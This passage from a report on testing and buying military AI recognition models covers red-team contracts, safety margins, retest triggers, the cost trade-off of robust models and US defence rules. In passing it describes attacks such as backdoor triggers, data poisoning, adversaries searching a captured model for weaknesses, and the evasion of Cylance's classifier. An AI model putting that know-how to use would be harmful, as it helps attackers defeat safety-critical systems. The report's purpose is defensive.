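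The threshold depends on how soon the navy notices an attack, so the red team should test that too. It could send boats in without warning the radar's operators, count the trips until somebody raises the alarm, and time the repair. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes a similar test for the US Air Force, where testers simulate a backdoor attack (one that uses a hidden trigger in a model) and check that the monitoring system detects the change.

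Before the work starts, the contract should define what counts as a successful attack and require a log of hours, spending and failed attempts. A bonus for each working attack would also help, since a team on a fixed fee gets paid the same if it gives up early.

### Safety margins, retest dates and triggers

The safety margin is the low estimate of the attack cost divided by the most the adversary could gain or spend. Because attack costs tend to fall, the margin shrinks over time. If they halve every h months, a margin of M lasts

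h × log₂ M months

where log₂ M is the number of times one can halve M before reaching 1. If costs halve every year, a margin of 4 lasts two years. The version of the harbour attack that lost $20,000 had a margin of only 1.05, which would last less than a month.

The buyer has to start retesting early enough to finish any repair before the margin runs out. If testing takes four months and a repair takes another two, a model with a two-year margin has to start its next test within 18 months. Nobody knows how fast attack costs fall, so it would be sensible to work out the date for both a fast and a slow rate.

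Costs can also fall suddenly, as they may have done for factoring in September 2026. A date in the calendar is no help then, so the buyer also needs a list of events that trigger an early retest:

- The enemy captures a drone or radar, and no longer has to pay to steal the model.
- Somebody publishes an attack on a similar model, which lowers the development cost.
- A new AI tool does work that used to take a team of engineers.
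- A state starts to arm a group that the buyer had assessed on its own budget.
- Repairs take longer than the buyer assumed, so the enemy gets more uses from each attack.
- The army gives the model a more important job, which raises the enemy's gain.

Somebody has to watch for each of these events and have the authority to order a test. Some events don't require a full test. For example, if repairs are taking twice as long as planned, the buyer can put the actual repair time into the formula and see whether the model still passes.

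### Whether a robust model is worth having

A model can meet its threshold and still be a bad purchase if it gives up too much accuracy on ordinary inputs in exchange. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when the exchange is worthwhile. Their comparison uses four quantities, some with different letters here to avoid a clash with the earlier formulas:

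| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | share of all inputs that are attacks |
| R | accuracy of the normal model |
| z | accuracy lost by making the model robust |
| w | harm from an error on an attacked input, as a multiple of the harm from an ordinary error |

They assume that every attack fools the normal model, and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, the average harm per input is

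normal model: (1 − q)(1 − R) + wq

robust model: (1 − q)(1 − R + z) + wq(1 − R + z)

The robust model does less harm if

wq(R − z) > (1 − q)z

The left side is the harm it prevents on attacked inputs, and the right side is the harm from its extra mistakes on ordinary ones. When all errors are equally harmful, w is 1 and the condition becomes

z < qR

In their example, the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. This is the same break-even share that Samsinger and colleagues calculated, for the extreme case where attacks always fool the undefended model.

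Raff and colleagues then add the extra cost of building the robust model. If this comes to D per prediction, and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth building only if an error costs more than

D / (qR − z)

For example, an extra $500,000 spread over ten million predictions is 5 cents per prediction. If the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, it is worth building only if an error costs more than about $11. If it loses a full point, z is greater than qR and the model isn't worth building at any price.

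They estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as normal training. That is far more than the elevenfold increase calculated earlier, so a buyer should ask the supplier for the actual figure.

### Controls outside the model

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models and should instead change the system around the model to make attacks rarer or less useful. They suggest several ways to do this.

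The owner can sign each training picture and its label with a cryptographic signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters either one. An attacker then can't change old data unnoticed, and the owner can go back to an earlier version if new data turns out to be bad. Regular retraining is also recommended, to shorten the useful life of an attack.

The owner can also check a random sample of the model's answers by hand to get an upper limit on q. If analysts review 1,000 randomly chosen radar tracks and find no disguised boats, the navy can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of tracks are attacks. This works only if the analysts would recognise a disguised boat, so they may need to check camera footage as well as radar.

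A defender can also make an attacker get past something other than the model. In one case that Raff and colleagues review, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. A more robust model might have helped, but Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key. A navy could similarly require fishing boats to carry a registered transponder, and send a patrol to any boat without one, however the model classifies it.

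Keeping the model's details secret may also help. In some tests, attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Secrecy made much less difference in RAND's image test, so the buyer should measure how much secrecy protects its own model.

The advice against robust models is meant for ordinary companies, and the military is an exception for two reasons. Across eight case studies, Raff and colleagues found robust methods most useful when attackers had already stolen data, or when the owner had to hand the model to people who could take it apart. In their example, outsiders worked out which pieces of text made the anti-virus program Cylance trust a file, then added them to malicious files. A drone that crashes behind enemy lines gives the enemy a similar opportunity. Raff and colleagues also treat governments as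 a special case, because their adversaries include states that can pursue many kinds of attack at once.

A military buyer should therefore consider both. The outside controls are often the better value, as with the patrol that seizes boats, but an enemy with a copy of the model can search it for weaknesses indefinitely.

### When one error is catastrophic

The comparison between a normal and a robust model works best when errors are common and each does limited harm. It gives strange results when a single error on an attacked input could be a disaster. The table uses the earlier example, in which the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked.

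| Harm from an error on an attacked input (w) | Lowest acceptable accuracy of the robust model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.05% |
| 10 | 86.3% |
| 100 | 47.3% |
| 1,000 | 8.6% |

In the last row, the formula ranks a robust model that is wrong more than nine times out of ten above a normal model that is right 95% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, and the robust model ranks higher because the normal model's rare disasters outweigh everything else. But no navy would want either model, and the formula provides no way to reject both.

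Raff and colleagues also rate several kinds of attack, including all poisoning of training data, as having almost no risk because they are so unlikely, even where they consider the harm large. An unlikely attack can still be a large risk if it does enough damage, though their rating may be reasonable for a shop. Suppose a missile-warning model examines a million radar tracks a year, and one track in ten million is a successful attack that leads to $20 billion of damage. The army can expect one such attack every ten years, and an average loss of $2 billion a year.

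The probability isn't stable either, because the enemy chooses when to attack. If it saves its attack for the first night of a war, anyone who checks q before then will find that it is zero.

For a mission like this, the buyer should first limit what one error can do, for example by requiring a second sensor of a different kind to confirm an alarm or a person to approve the response. It should then decide how much harm is acceptable if the model fails completely. If a complete failure could still do more harm than that, the buyer shouldn't use the model for the mission, however much an attack would cost.

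### What official rules require

The main public rule in the United States is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires testing that provides "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the earlier wording, "ensure", was stricter.

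The directive doesn't define either word in "realistic and practicable," so a tester could read the break-even condition into the phrase. On that reading, a countermeasure isn't practicable if the enemy can't afford it, and isn't realistic if the enemy would lose money on it. But the tester could just as well take the phrase to cover any countermeasure that works outdoors.

Several other provisions correspond to steps in the procedure:

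- Testers have to verify that any AI in the weapon is "robust according to design requirements", so the level of robustness depends on what the buyer wrote into the requirements.
- The amount of testing has to match the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of outside interference. This is the harm to the weapon's owner and to bystanders, rather than the gain to the enemy.
- Before a weapon enters service, officials have to check that its developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
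- An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if the countermeasures expected from the enemy change substantially. This is an official version of a retest trigger.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive also assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but gives no figures for them.

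The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as a reconnaissance drone that only takes pictures, but covers a weapon that uses a recognition model to point out targets to its operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring more recognition models under the rules.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public as of early December. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing.

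The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system wasn't designed for, but the definition doesn't mention attackers. A separate passage tells agencies to ensure that no adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system that the armed forces depend on. No recognition model could meet that standard if it were read literally, because an enemy can degrade any model's performance by hiding targets under a roof or a net. The passage also covers commercial companies, and its main purpose may be to stop suppliers from switching off their products.

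The Department of Defense has issued more detailed guidance since late 2024. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic operating conditions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems still in development. A companion volume, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommends adversarial and continuous testing and covers how to use the results to quantify risks. In March 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported a further manual on cyber testing during development.

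According to LawAI, Congress's defence act for the 2026 fiscal year calls for a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, and for guidelines on buying new ones. The House draft for 2027 tells the Pentagon to update its directive, while the Senate draft is more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the new legislation's path through the full Congress as uncertain.

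Neither the directive nor the memorandum sets a threshold based on what an attack would cost. No other public American or allied rule appears to set one either, though this is less certain for the detailed manuals and allied countries' rules. A secret rule could also exist, since the memorandum ordered a classified annex.

The closest equivalent among allies is probably the Common Criteria, but its points system scores the attacker's effort without counting the attacker's gain. A buyer who wants a cost-based threshold therefore has to write it into the contract. The American directive allows this because it leaves the required level of robustness to the design requirements.

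### Signs of a bad threshold

A contract should give the acceptance threshold as a range, because the estimates behind it may be wrong. For the harbour radar, the navy's best guesses might lead it to require a success rate below 5.25%, but an error of a factor of two in each estimate can lower that figure to 0.69%. A model that scores 4% therefore passes only if those guesses are all about right. The contract should also specify who decides when a result falls between the two figures.

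The navy should also examine the choice of adversaries, especially if it changed after the test. Suppose the harbour model withstands the team imitating the smuggling group but not the team imitating a state, and the supplier then suggests that no state is interested in this harbour. The supplier may be right, but the navy should ask what new intelligence supports the claim and why nobody mentioned it earlier. To prevent the list of adversaries from being changed to suit the result, the navy can date the list, have intelligence staff rather than the project's managers approve it, and publish the result for every adversary, including those it decided to leave out.

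The most serious fault in the test may be that it missed a cheap attack. A red team of machine-learning engineers will probably spend its time on reflectors, because they are interesting to design. The smugglers might instead sail close beside a real fishing boat, so that the radar detects only one vessel, or pay a fisherman $1,000 to carry the weapons. If the test report contains only attacks that require an engineer, the threshold is based on the wrong price. The navy could begin by asking a few local fishermen how they would get past the radar, which would cost very little and might make the 435 trips unnecessary.
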